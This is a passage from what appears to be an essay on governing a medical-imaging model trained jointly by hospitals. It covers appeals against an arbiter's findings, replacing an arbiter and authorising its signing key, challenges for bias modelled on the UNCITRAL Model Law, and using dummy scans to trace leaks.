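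Rival states should therefore agree on the technical examination first and keep it independent of any decision about blame, so that the examination can continue even if a state ends the process of deciding blame. The penalty also has to work without a court. For example, each side could deposit money in a third country before training.

### Appeals, replacements and an accused arbiter

The losing hospital should have one chance to appeal, within perhaps 30 days. It can argue that the arbiter departed from the analysis plan, ignored an explanation or drew a conclusion that the scans don't support. The appointing institution then chooses a second expert to examine the same scans. The clinics should keep the model switched off in the meantime. An appeal after a tribunal's award would be much narrower, because under the UNCITRAL Model Law a court can set an award aside for reasons such as an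 unfair procedure but generally does not reconsider the facts.

An arbiter may close, lose its only expert or acquire a new owner with ties to a hospital. Before training, the hospitals should name two substitutes and ask an outside institution to appoint another if neither is available. The trustees' programs recognise the arbiter's requests by its signing key, so a replacement needs a new key. The outside institution should authorise that key in the log, because if every hospital had to sign the change, Hospital C could stop the case by refusing.

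Hospital C could also accuse the arbiter of bias whenever a case goes badly. The Model Law normally gives a party 15 days after learning of the grounds to challenge an arbitrator, and the tribunal may continue while a court considers the challenge. The hospitals can copy both rules. If the institution finds real grounds for doubt, it should appoint a substitute, who should repeat the analysis rather than approve the old one.

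A leak is more urgent. If there is credible evidence that the arbiter has sold scans, the trustees should stop answering its requests at once, and the substitute should take custody of its machines. The log shows which scans the arbiter could have read. The hospitals can also add a few dummy scans to every opening. The enclave creates these scans, and no hospital has them in its archive. If one turns up for sale, the leak did not come from a hospital's archive, and the arbiter becomes the main suspect.
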